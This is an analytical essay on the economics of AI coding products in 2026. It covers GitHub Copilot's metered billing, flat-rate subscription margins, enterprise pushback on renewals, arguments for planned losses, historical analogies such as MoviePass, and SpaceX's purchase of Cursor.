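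Replit has since made surprise bills less likely. Under its current billing terms, customers can do everyday work in a free mode, up to an allowance, and the software asks them to confirm before it starts a paid action.

### GitHub Copilot in 2026

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took much longer to change its pricing. Copilot reportedly lost about $20 per user a month in early 2023, but GitHub (2026) didn't announce token-based billing until late April 2026, to start on June 1. Until then, a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost a customer the same. GitHub acknowledged more plainly than most companies have that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference, and it called the old system "no longer sustainable".

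GitHub kept its plan prices at $10 a month for Pro, $39 for Pro+, $19 per user for Business and $39 for Enterprise. Each plan now included credits, worth one cent each according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), which GitHub deducted at each model's list price. Customers who ran out could no longer continue with a cheaper model and had to buy more credits or stop. Simple code completion remained free.

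GitHub originally planned to give individuals credits equal to the plan price. By June the allowances were larger, according to Noqta (2026), with $15 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $200 on a new $100 plan called Max. A Max customer who used all the credits would therefore pay half of list price, and GitHub would lose money on that customer if its own costs were more than half of list price.

Businesses could pool their credits. Suppose a company has ten Business seats, and nine people use $5 of tokens each while the tenth uses $100. Their $145 total is less than the $190 in the pool, so the company pays nothing extra. Without pooling, it would owe another $81 for the tenth person. Pooling makes bills more predictable, but light users within each customer still pay for heavy ones, much as they do under a flat rate.

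Heavy users of agents reacted angrily. GitHub let customers preview their bills before the change, and *Copilot's Flat Rate Dies June 1* cites a developer whose April use cost $39.07 under the old rules and would have cost $902.72 under the new ones. It also cites TechCrunch's reports of bills going from $29 to almost $750 and from $50 to about $3,000. After June 1, some customers claimed to have used up a month's credits in a day, according to the French article *Combien coûte l'IA ?*.

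These are extreme cases, because people whose bills hardly changed had little reason to post them. Some previews may also have been wrong, since GitHub warned that older versions of its software could show inaccurate prices, according to *The GitHub Copilot Bill Came Due. Here's What Engineering Leaders Should Do*. But even if tokens cost GitHub only a quarter of list price, serving the developer with the $902.72 preview would have cost about $226, nearly six times the $39 bill.

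GitHub's early results were good. IT之家's *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026) reports that GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff on June 24 that June was the best month in the company's history and that use of Copilot had surged. Fedorov gave no figures, but he thought the surge meant GitHub wouldn't need a large price rise.

That is weak evidence about whether customers would stay. A company that starts charging for heavy use can expect more revenue in the first month, before customers have had time to cancel. Existing business customers also had extra credits over the summer, $30 per Business seat and $70 per Enterprise seat. But GitHub was still refusing new individual subscribers when metering began (GitHub 2026), so much of the growth probably came from people who already had accounts.

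The extra credits ended on August 31. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) calculates that businesses then got 37 to 44 percent fewer credits for the same price. The bill per seat would have risen from $19 to $30 for a Business customer who used exactly $30 per seat, and from $39 to $70 for an Enterprise customer who used $70.

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that credit use by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled. The quarter ended on September 30, so it included only one month without the extra credits. The increase still makes it unlikely that heavy users left in large numbers. But the figure combines included and purchased credits, and it could be the same if a tenth of customers had left and the rest had used much more.

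Metering also exposed GitHub to the risk that customers would run up bills and not pay them. Under a flat-rate plan, a customer owes no more than the fixed fee, even if their usage costs GitHub more. GitHub (2026) announced that from September 1, new business customers paying by credit card or PayPal would have to pay for each seat before anyone could use it, and that existing ones would have to pay at the start of each month from October. GitHub could also require further payment during the month from customers who exceeded their allowance.

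### What a $200 subscription can buy

OpenAI and Anthropic still sell flat-rate plans to individuals, with weekly caps on use. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, bought each of their plans and ran long coding tasks until it reached the cap. It then calculated what those tokens would have cost at list price, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. Many people had assumed that a $200 plan bought at most about $2,000 of tokens a month. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that SemiAnalysis got about $8,000 from Anthropic's Claude Max and $14,000 from OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro.

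*AI's Affordability Crisis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) concludes that Anthropic subsidizes customers by up to 40 times and OpenAI by up to 70 times, but it treats list price as cost. As tbreak points out, the $14,000 figure for OpenAI is what the tokens would sell for, and OpenAI may spend much less to produce them. In posts reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur, SemiAnalysis assumed a 75 percent gross margin on tokens sold at list price. On that assumption, a subscriber who used their full allowance would cost Anthropic $2,000 and OpenAI $3,500.

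The companies' accounts make the 75 percent assumption look reasonable, though DSHR's Blog calls it implausible. Anthropic's gross margin was 85 percent in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's was about 66 percent in 2025 if the only cost counted is inference for paying users. Both averages include sales to subscribers who paid less than list price, so margins on list-price sales were probably higher.

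A plan's margin also depends on how much of the allowance its average subscriber uses. If the plan's price is *P*, its full allowance is worth *V* at list price, tokens cost a fraction *c* of list price to produce, and the average subscriber uses a share *u* of the allowance, the gross margin is

1 − (*u* × *c* × *V*) / *P*.

The table uses SemiAnalysis's assumption, which makes *c* a quarter.

| Average share of the allowance used | Claude Max, $200 | ChatGPT Pro, $200 |
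|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 0% | −75% |
| 25% | −150% | −338% |
| 100% | −900% | −1,650% |

Both plans lose a lot of money on anyone who uses nearly all of their allowance. They can still make money if most subscribers use only a few percent of it. Anthropic's accounts suggest that such low use is common, because even if individual subscribers accounted for all of its reported serving costs, it would have had a margin of about 25 percent on them. On a plan like Claude Max, that would mean average use of 7.5 percent of the allowance. Anthropic's cheaper plans have different allowances, so this is only a rough guide.

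List price matters more when a company has too few chips. If serving a subscriber means turning away a business that would pay $8,000 for the same tokens, Anthropic loses that sale. But few subscribers would pay $8,000, so Anthropic couldn't collect close to that much from them by abolishing the plan.

Application companies have a harder time matching these plans. A startup that buys tokens at list price would pay $8,000 to give a customer an allowance that Anthropic can provide for perhaps $2,000. Its own $200 plan would lose money once the customer used more than 2.5 percent of that allowance, compared with 10 percent for Anthropic. The startup can lower its costs by negotiating a discount or using cheaper models.

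### What customers did about larger bills

Many companies spent more on AI than planned, then set limits but kept using the tools. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, according to *The GitHub Copilot Bill Came Due*, which cites The Information. It then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, still 75 times the price of a $20 plan.

Other employers set similar limits. SemiAnalysis interviewed a director at a listed cybersecurity company that allowed junior staff $800 a month and senior staff $1,600 to $4,000. Employees who went over the limit talked to their manager and kept their access. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, a programmer, says he thinks companies that spend $200 or more per user are a far better business than consumers who pay $10 to $20. He was using about $1,000 of tokens a month, at list price, from each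 of the two suppliers.

Consumers have been much less willing to pay. Willison cites OpenAI's figures from February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, so about 5.6 percent of users paid. A startup that sells to employers therefore has more room to raise prices than one that sells to individuals, at least if employees use its product for work as valuable as programming. Millward reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office workers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have.

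Microsoft is introducing usage-based billing for small businesses cautiously. From December 1, 2026, those with Microsoft 365 Copilot get it by default, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user a month. The resellers who manage their accounts can set the limit to zero.

DSHR's Blog quotes the head of a small company whose spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved the company to token-based pricing in May 2026. If its usage stayed the same, the company had been paying about 14 percent of the new price. If tokens cost Anthropic a quarter of the new price, the old plan covered about 57 percent of Anthropic's cost.

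The best evidence about retention would come from tracking everyone who was a customer before a price change and counting how many still paid six or twelve months later, with light and heavy users counted separately. Cursor, Replit and GitHub do not appear to have published such figures. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent doesn't show how many customers stayed, because higher spending by those who remain can offset the loss of those who leave. If ten customers spent the same amount, nine left and the tenth began spending 90 times as much, net revenue retention would also be 900 percent.

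The clearest examples of customers resisting higher prices come from Cursor's large accounts. Cursor had moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and by July 2026 annual contracts were coming up for renewal. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes an IT consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage and settled for $250,000.

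The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva also faced renewals at about five times the previous price. Sanofi's chief digital officer said the company might not renew, because Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, was a better deal. This handful of complaints came from customers who were negotiating and had a reason to talk up their alternatives. Customers who renewed without complaint wouldn't appear in such a report.

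The consulting firm's case still suggests that Cursor has little control over its price, because it asked for $1.5 million and accepted a sixth of that. If the firm's use cost Cursor close to $1.5 million, Cursor settled for a loss of more than $1.2 million a year. If it cost less than $250,000, Cursor had first asked for more than six times its cost. Cursor's cost of serving the firm isn't public, and the firm may have agreed to use less.

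Some customers are leaving both companies' tools. Constantin reports that firms have cut coding bills by as much as 97 percent with open-source harnesses, the software that gives a model its files and carries out its commands. The largest savings probably also depend on using cheaper models. Tom's Hardware describes firms turning to Chinese and open-source models to make their budgets last, although hardly any businesses on Ramp used them.

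The consulting firm had money to spend on AI. It expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, up from almost nothing the year before and more than six times what Cursor had asked for.

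## Testing the reasons investors and founders give for losses

Investors and founders who defend a loss usually call it an investment. The company pays to win customers now and earns the money back from them later. Whether this works depends largely on how long the customers stay.

### What a planned loss has to earn back

Suppose a company loses $6 a month on each customer for a year and then earns $14 a month. On the earlier $20 plan, a customer who uses 8 million tokens costs $26 a month to serve, so the company loses $6. It would earn $14 if it doubled the price to $40 or if the customer's token bill fell from $24 to $4.

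If 5 percent of customers leave each month, all of them pay in the first month, 95 percent in the second, about 90 percent in the third, and so on. During the first year, the average customer pays for

1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + … + 0.95^11 = (1 − 0.95^12) / 0.05 = 9.19 months.

After a year, 0.95^12, or 54 percent, of customers remain. Averaged over everyone who signed up, the months they go on to pay for come to

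0.95^12 / 0.05 = 10.81 months.

On each customer, the company loses $6 a month for 9.19 months and earns $14 a month for 10.81 months, a net gain of about $96. The table repeats the calculation for higher rates of customers leaving.

| Customers who leave each month | Loss in the first year | Profit afterwards | Result per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $55.16 | $151.30 | +$96.14 |
| 10% | $43.05 | $39.54 | −$3.51 |
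| 15% | $34.31 | $13.28 | −$21.03 |

At 15 percent, the company loses less in the first year because customers leave sooner, but only 14 percent of them are left when the profitable months begin. In general, if a share *s* of customers stays from one month to the next, the result is

(20 × *s*^12 − 6) / (1 − *s*).

This is positive only if more than 30 percent of customers last the year, so no more than about 9.5 percent can leave each month. The sum leaves out research and other overheads. It also leaves out discounting (counting later money as worth less), which would reduce the gain because the losses come first.

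### Andreessen Horowitz's defence of low margins

The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Cursor, argues that a cheap plan with a poor margin can attract customers for more profitable plans. Companies often start with unlimited use, then add limits and charge for anything beyond them. According to the firm, even model companies have typically cut costs meaningfully, with little effect on revenue, by limiting the heaviest 5 percent of users. It also argues that model companies have to compete on price because none has a monopoly.

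The firm would judge a startup by how many free users begin to pay, how many individual users lead to company contracts, and whether each group of customers keeps paying and spends more over time. These are sensible tests. For example, a company that loses $6 a month on each of 1,000 individual subscribers loses $72,000 a year. A contract for 100 seats at $40 a month each, with a 50 percent gross margin, brings in $24,000 a year in gross profit. The individual plan pays for itself if it leads to at least three such contracts that the company wouldn't have won otherwise.

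a16z's argument depends on large firms repaying the losses on individuals, but a16z gives no conversion or retention figures for any company. Cursor's history partly supports the argument, because its margin improved as it trained its own model and sold more to large firms. But some of those large firms resisted higher prices at renewal.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was a very good result for the investors, but it doesn't show that Cursor's subscriptions would have earned back the money lost on them, since an acquirer may want the staff, the data or the models. Wang, Bornstein and Casado wrote for the firm in *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (August 2026) that AI coding had reached only about 1 percent of its potential market. Even a market a hundred times larger would help only a company that sells above cost. Bornstein and Casado also wrote the 2020 warning about thin AI margins.

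The firm has an obvious interest in the debate. *Do Revenue and Margins Still Matter in AI?* (George and Stebbings, 2025) describes George, one of the firm's partners, as investing in a new wave of AI startups. In its defence of low margins, the firm finds it puzzling that any investor would disparage startups, which is a poor attitude for judging them. It does concede, as most critics would agree, that low margins will sometimes be fatal and that companies with negative margins should be worth less.

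### Replit's case for product before margin

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, argued in an April 2026 interview with 20VC, *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing*, that a company that cuts costs too early ends up with a worse product and loses to its rivals. Replit had raised $922 million by then, most recently at a valuation of $9 billion, so Masad benefits if investors are patient about margins.

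According to Podcast Digest's *Replit CEO*, a third-party summary of the interview, Masad applied the programmers' saying "premature optimization is the root of all evil" to margins. Replit changes its choice of models every three to six months. It uses Anthropic's models for its main agent and sends cheaper work, such as searching code, to Google's Gemini. Masad thought the time to focus on cost was when models stop improving quickly, because a small model trained for one job can then replace an expensive general one. He thought coding models were approaching that point.

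Postponing cost cuts is reasonable if the company can make them later without customers noticing. A startup that sends every request to a flagship model can later send the easy ones to a cheaper model. Withdrawing a promise of unlimited use for $20 is much harder. Replit's margin rose from minus 14 to 23 percent within a few months in 2025, so at least some of these costs can be cut quickly.

Masad's timing is more doubtful. Luu, a programmer, describes using 2026 models to build a new text-search engine with minutes of human work, which Luu thinks would once have cost millions of dollars. If coding models are still improving like this, a company that waits for a plateau may wait a long time. In the example where 5 percent of customers leave each month, losing $6 a month for two years instead of one turns the $96 gain into a loss of about $3. A plateau would also let every rival switch to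 cheaper models at about the same time, and competition could then erase much of the saving.

### Inference as the new sales and marketing

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, argues in *Inference is the New Sales & Marketing Spend* that some AI companies spend on computing what others spend on salespeople and advertising. An expensive model produces results that impress customers, who then tell other people. His examples are Cursor, which did little conventional marketing, and Lovable, which reached $300 million of annual recurring revenue by January 2026 without paying for advertising.

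Lemkin describes two budgets that can work. The last column subtracts the marketing from the margin.

| Approach | Gross margin | Sales and marketing, share of revenue | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend on inference | 50–60% | Under 10% | More than 40% |
| Spend on sales | 75–80% | 40–50% | 25–40% |

On these numbers, spending on inference is the better choice. Lemkin warns that no company can afford both costs for long. A company with a 50 percent gross margin that spends 40 percent of its revenue on sales and marketing has 10 percent left, which would rarely be enough to pay for engineers and everything else. Lemkin mistakenly says that its operating margin would be negative before it paid any engineers.

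Cursor doesn't fit the first budget because its gross margin was minus 23 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2026. It would have lost money even if it had spent nothing on marketing. Lovable's estimated gross margin of 35 percent is closer, but still well below 50 percent.

Inference also differs from advertising in when the company pays for it. A company may spend $300 on advertisements once to win a customer, but if it serves that customer at a loss, it pays for inference every month, and it pays most for the customers who use the product most. Inference spending counts as marketing only to the extent that it brings in new customers.

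Lemkin says a company should always spend another $1 million on inference if that brings in $10 million of revenue. This is good advice at a 50 percent gross margin, but at minus 20 percent the new revenue would add $2 million to the loss. A company can check whether better models attract customers by giving half of its new users a cheaper model and comparing how many people each half refers.

According to Podcast Digest, Masad agreed with Lemkin and credited free tokens for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with much of the enthusiasm for AI coding in late 2025 and early 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave those tokens away, can produce tokens for far less than a startup pays for them. The example therefore supports Lemkin's view better for model companies than for application companies.

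Lemkin also has a stake in these companies, having invested more than $200 million in business software startups, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *We replaced our sales team with 20 AI agents*. Still, Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, has published a more cautious article. It describes a company in SaaStr's fund, with $100 million of recurring revenue, that planned to spend another $6 million a year on inference to get ahead of competitors. If the competitors spend the same, the company gives up 6 points of margin just to keep its position. The article predicts that most AI startups will struggle.

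### Zitron's case that the losses are structural

Ed Zitron, the writer who made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, thinks none of these plans can work. His 2025 article *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* describes startups passing their revenue to model companies, which pass it on to cloud companies. Perplexity, an AI search company, spent 164 percent of its 2024 revenue on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI. Like Ding, Zitron expects that costs won't fall, because newer models use more tokens. He also argues that customers won't pay the full cost, and that even usage-based pricing won't produce a profit, because useful coding work takes more computing than people or businesses can afford.

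If Zitron were right on all of these points, the profitable months in the customer-lifetime example would never arrive. A startup couldn't expect cheaper tokens from a supplier that was losing money on them, and it couldn't raise its own prices.

Zitron also earns money from his position. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a *Wired* profile that describes his public relations firm, popular podcast and newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. A premium subscription to the newsletter costs $70 a year, and readers presumably expect criticism of AI companies.

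The accounts and reports that appeared in 2026 make it possible to check several of his claims.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would spend at least $15 billion on computing in 2025 | Right: about $17 billion, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| Model companies can't provide inference at a profit | Wrong on average: gross margins of 33% at OpenAI in 2025 and 85% at Anthropic in early 2026 |
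| Anthropic's costs will always rise in line with its revenue | Wrong so far: revenue rose 14-fold in a year and computing costs about fourfold |
| Anthropic's first operating profit might not last | Right: it made an operating loss in the next quarter |
| Businesses can't afford to pay for the computing they use | Wrong for many: about 250 customers each brought Anthropic over $10 million in a year |
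| Cursor had no realistic buyer | Wrong: SpaceX bought it for $60 billion |

The customer count comes from Rijo. The Cursor claim and its outcome come from Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, a very critical review of Zitron's forecasts.

Zitron's claim about Anthropic's profit was right, but partly for the wrong reason. In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic expected to make an operating profit in the second quarter. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron attributed the profit to a discount from SpaceX, which charged Anthropic less than the full $1.25 billion a month in May and June. The discount could have accounted for the whole $974 million profit, since the two months would have cost $2.5 billion at full price and a 39 percent discount would have been enough.

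But Anthropic paid SpaceX the full price in the third quarter and still made an operating profit, excluding its one-off donation charge. The discount therefore can't be the only reason Anthropic's business improved. Zitron's broader point about costs does get some support from that quarter, because Anthropic's computing spending rose by about 78 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with about 32 cents in the second quarter.

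The article also cast doubt on Anthropic's reported revenue, because the company's chief financial officer had said under oath in March 2026 that revenue to date exceeded $5 billion, which seemed too low to fit the leaked figures. The leaks turned out to be accurate. They gave $4.5 billion for 2025 and $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the filed accounts give $4.6 billion and $4.7 billion. The sworn statement was true, but the total was well above $5 billion.

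An earlier estimate by Zitron put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at only $3.6 billion. Luu cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that the spreadsheet behind the estimate counted some days twice, left others out and treated two months as one. Fixing those errors brought the total into line with the reported figures.

Zitron's claims about run rates have been better supported. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, not the $70 billion reported earlier, because the larger number included sales that its cloud partners count as their own. Anthropic's run rate was more reliable, since the company later reported revenue close to that rate.

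His forecasts of collapse are harder to score. In one that his critics often count as a failure, he predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Luu doesn't count the forecast as wrong, but considers it almost uninformative because any company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other.

The largest model companies were not close to running out of money, although smaller startups could find it much harder to raise more. Zitron (2026) says in *Running Dry* that the AI boom will end when investors stop paying for it, and points out that OpenAI sought $30 billion in the autumn and raised only $11 billion. But OpenAI still had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. It had burned $3.7 billion in the previous three months, according to The Information, a rate at which the money would last almost five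 years. Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

Zitron's argument has been most accurate for application companies that buy tokens at list price and sell them at a flat rate. He expected the model companies' margins to stay poor, but they improved sharply.

### Amazon, Uber and Netflix

People who defend AI startups' losses often point to successful companies that once lost money. a16z names Amazon, Netflix, Uber and DoorDash as companies that critics dismissed because of low margins, and others add Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The companies' own reports show that most of them were not selling below cost.

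| Company | Period | Gross margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2000 | 24% | Net loss of $1.4 billion |
| Netflix, DVD rental | 2002 | About 50% | Net loss of over $20 million |
| Netflix, streaming | 2019 | 38% | Net profit of $1.9 billion, with $3.3 billion of cash burned |
| Uber | 2018 | 50%, before depreciation | Operating loss of $3.0 billion |
| AWS | First quarter of 2015 | Not published | Operating profit of $265 million |

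Amazon's 24 percent gross margin leaves out the cost of running its warehouses and packing orders. Including those costs lowers the margin to about 9 percent, which is thin but still positive. Amazon ended its losses by cutting 1,300 jobs and closing warehouses in 2001, while sales grew from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $5.3 billion in 2003, the year of its first annual profit. Growth helped because each order contributed something towards overheads, whereas each sale at an AI startup with a negative gross margin adds to the loss.

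Netflix made its first annual profit in 2003, as subscriptions grew faster than its overheads. The cash it burned in the late 2010s went mostly on films and series, which cost the same to make however many people watch them. This spending resembles training a model much more than serving one, and Netflix later covered it with more subscribers and higher prices. The comparison may help justify a model company's losses, but it does little to justify those of a startup whose token bill rises with every request.

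Uber is the closest match to an AI startup. It used investors' money to offer cheap rides, and its customers could easily switch to another app. Uber also counted some rider discounts as marketing, much as some AI startups do with inference for free users, so its 50 percent margin is higher than it would otherwise be. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, after raising fares, cutting thousands of jobs and leaving several expensive markets. It said it was losing $1 billion a year in China, where its rival Didi could also afford to subsidize rides, and it sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016.

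The AWS comparison is the weakest. AWS opened in 2006, but Amazon didn't publish separate results for it until 2015, and those showed a profit. AWS may have lost money in its early years, but it charged by use from the start, so its heaviest customers paid the most. It cut prices dozens of times as its costs fell. The comparison fits a model company that sells tokens, but not a startup with a flat-rate plan.

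### MoviePass

MoviePass, an American cinema subscription, was a subsidized flat-rate business that failed. In August 2017 it cut its price to $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. It usually paid cinemas the full price of each ticket, about $9 on average. At that price, it made about $1 a month on a customer who saw one film, lost about $8 on one who saw two, and lost about $26 on one who saw four.

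The offer attracted more than three million subscribers within a year, including many frequent cinemagoers. In the second quarter of 2018, MoviePass's parent company spent more than twice its revenue on the direct costs of the service, which is a gross margin below minus 100 percent. MoviePass ran short of cash that July and briefly could not pay for tickets. It soon limited customers to three films a month, and most of them left. The service closed in September 2019, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy in January 2020.

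MoviePass had hoped to earn money from data about its customers and from a share of cinemas' ticket and snack sales, but the large cinema chains had little reason to give it a share. AMC, the largest chain and MoviePass's biggest supplier, became a rival in June 2018 when it started its own subscription at $19.95 a month for up to three films a week. Anthropic, a supplier to Cursor, likewise became its rival with Claude Code. Two MoviePass executives later pleaded guilty in a fraud case. Prosecutors said the executives had told investors the $9.95 plan was sustainable when they knew it was a temporary gimmick.

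AI startups have a large advantage over MoviePass because the cost of a given AI task has fallen very quickly, while cinema tickets didn't get cheaper. A startup that limits use and can switch to cheaper models is therefore in a much better position than MoviePass was, but one that promises unlimited use of the newest model has a quite similar business.

### When a planned loss pays

A planned loss pays off only if customers stay, costs fall or prices rise, rivals can't copy the strategy, and funding lasts until the company is profitable. The customer-lifetime example, which assumes that 5 percent of customers leave each month, gives an idea of how far a company can fall short on each condition and still recover the loss.

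Customers have to stay both during the discount and after it ends. If the company reaches its $14 monthly profit by doubling the price, some customers will leave when the price rises. The company can lose up to 64 percent of those who remain after the first year and still break even, provided the rest then leave at the usual rate and cost the same to serve. But if the plan already has 10 percent of customers leaving each month, it has no room for further losses when the price rises.

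Falling token costs spare customers a sudden price rise, but rivals' costs usually fall too. If competition held the later profit to $4 a month per customer instead of $14, the company would lose about $12 on each customer. To break even, it needs to keep at least $5.10 a month, which is likely only if rivals can't easily copy the saving or win over its customers.

Funding has to cover more than the loss on one group of customers, because the company keeps signing up new ones while the old ones are still unprofitable. If it adds 10,000 customers a month, its total loss before overheads grows to about $5.9 million by the 20th month, and its first profitable month is the 21st. If it signs up customers twice as fast, it needs twice as much money. If investors stop funding it after the 12th month, it will have lost $3.9 million and no customer will have reached a profitable month.

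## Working out who gains from a loss-making sale

A startup's loss on a sale doesn't show whether the sale did any good overall. The customer or the company that supplies the model may gain more than the startup loses. Judging the sale means adding up what all three gain or lose.

### One sale, three parties

The customer in the earlier example pays $20 a month for a service that costs the startup $26. Suppose the service is worth $60 to this customer, meaning they would pay up to $60 for it. The customer gains $40 and the startup loses $6, so the sale creates $34 of value. If the service is worth only $22 to the customer, they gain $2, the startup still loses $6, and the sale destroys $4 of value.

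These sums treat the whole $26 as resources used up, but $24 of it is the token bill, which includes the supplier's margin. If that margin is $16, the supplier spends only $8 on computing. Adding the startup's $2 for hosting and support brings the resources used to $10, so even the $22 sale creates a net gain of $12.

| Worth to the customer | Supplier's margin | Customer | Startup | Supplier | Total |
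|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | +$40 | −$6 | $0 | +$34 |
| $22 | $0 | +$2 | −$6 | $0 | −$4 |
| $60 | $16 | +$40 | −$6 | +$16 | +$50 |
| $22 | $16 | +$2 | −$6 | +$16 | +$12 |

The startup's accounts look the same in all four rows. In the last two, its loss is partly a transfer, because its investors put in $6 and the supplier gains $16.

A $16 margin on a $24 bill is 67 percent, about what OpenAI earned on paying users in 2025. At Anthropic's 85 percent margin, the supplier would keep $20.40 and the $22 sale would create $16.40. Even if the supplier's cost were calculated from all of Anthropic's computing, including training, the sale would create $6.80.

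The result changes if the supplier is short of chips. If it could have sold the same tokens to another buyer for $24, the supplier gains nothing extra from the startup's order. The $22 sale then destroys at least $4, whatever the supplier's margin, because the other buyer valued the tokens more. Anthropic's short-notice purchases of computing in the third quarter of 2026 suggest it had little spare capacity at the time. The same sale can be worthwhile a year later if the chips would otherwise stand idle.

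### What the price changes

Let *v* be what the service is worth to the customer, *p* the price, *k* the startup's cost and *m* the supplier's margin. The three gains add up to

(*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *k*) + *m* = *v* − *k* + *m*.

The price the customer pays doesn't change the total gain from the sale. If the customer who values the product at $60 paid $40 instead of $20, the customer would gain $20 and the startup would earn $14, but with the supplier's $16 the total would still be $50. The price of tokens doesn't change the total either. If the supplier cut the monthly bill from $24 to $14 and the customer still paid $20, the startup would make $4 instead of losing $6, and the supplier's margin would fall by the same $10.

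The zero-sum reading is therefore right about the price of a sale that would happen anyway, since every dollar one party gains from a change in price comes from another party. But if the service is worth more than the resources it uses, the sale as a whole creates value, which supports the efficiency reading. Even a sale that creates a lot of value may never earn the startup a profit.

The startup could end its loss on customers like the one who values the service at $60 by charging them more. No price works for customers who value it at $22, because they leave if the startup charges more than that, and it loses money if it charges less than $26. It can break even on them only if the token bill falls to $20 or less. The supplier could afford to charge that little, since the tokens cost it $8, but it has no reason to offer a discount while the startup's investors keep paying $24.

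Prices affect the total indirectly, by changing who buys and how much they use. On a flat-rate plan, an extra token costs the customer nothing, so customers use some tokens on work worth less than the computing it requires. Suppose the last 3 million of the $60 customer's 8 million tokens add only $2 of value. Those tokens cost the supplier $3 to produce and the startup $9 to buy.

| | No cap | Cap at 5 million tokens |
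|---|---|---|
| Customer | +$40 | +$38 |
| Startup | −$6 | +$3 |
| Supplier | +$16 | +$10 |
| Total | +$50 | +$51 |

The cap turns the startup's loss into a profit and creates an extra dollar of value by avoiding waste. Most of the startup's gain comes at the supplier's expense, because the supplier sells fewer tokens.

### How Cursor's supplier became its rival

Cursor's suppliers welcomed its business at first. *Cursor’s crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's startup fund invested early and that the editor, released in March 2023, ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor grew so fast that its suppliers had to plan their capacity around it. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said it accounted for "a really high double-digit percent" of their revenue from developers, according to *Cursor CEO on Scaling Through 'Mayhem' and the Coming 'iPhone Moment'* (Founderboat, 2025),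 a write-up of an interview.

Truell didn't name the suppliers, but he also described hunting for every available token of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic was very likely among them. A rough check suggests Cursor could have accounted for a large share of Anthropic's revenue. By one investment firm's uncertain estimate, Cursor was spending $650 million a year on models in mid-2025. That would have been 28 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time if Anthropic had received all of it, but some went to other suppliers.

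Cursor bought Sonnet tokens from several cloud companies and resellers. This protected it against shortages but probably gave it little power over the price, because they all sold Anthropic's model.

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. Cursor was best known for helping programmers write code faster, whereas Claude Code carried out whole tasks from instructions. Claude Code grew quickly after Anthropic released better models that May. By the beginning of 2026, it had a run rate of $2.5 billion and more than 300,000 business customers, Garfinkle reports. According to Asplund, it overtook Cursor in late 2025.

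Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in February 2026 to $3 billion by the end of April, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. But the company depended on a competitor for its main input. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*, a second-hand summary, reports that on January 5, 2026, Truell told staff at what one employee called an "emergency" meeting that Cursor had to build its own AI model, and that the company cancelled unnecessary meetings to free up time. Cursor had already launched its Composer model in the autumn of 2025, so the meeting seems to have given priority to a project already under way.

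Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Analytics Drift. A company that does this avoids much of the expense of teaching a model general language and programming, and can spend its money on the work its customers do. Cursor also had records of how programmers used its editor, which outsiders couldn't copy. Garfinkle reports that Composer beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, and that Composer 2 came in behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but was very cheap to run.

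### The $60 billion sale

To go further, Cursor needed far more computing power. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had plenty because it had absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. On April 21, SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay it $10 billion for joint work (Granda, 2026, *SpaceX x Cursor*). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Cursor dropped the funding round it had been negotiating. By June, Cursor was training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times more computing power than it had ever used, according to Fortune (2026).

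SpaceX announced on June 16 that it was exercising its option to buy Cursor, and it paid entirely in shares, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a statement by Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The Decoder described the purchase as "formally closed" that month, but wrote in the same article that it was expected to close in the third quarter. The purchase took effect on August 14, 2026, according to a regulatory filing that Verdict cites.

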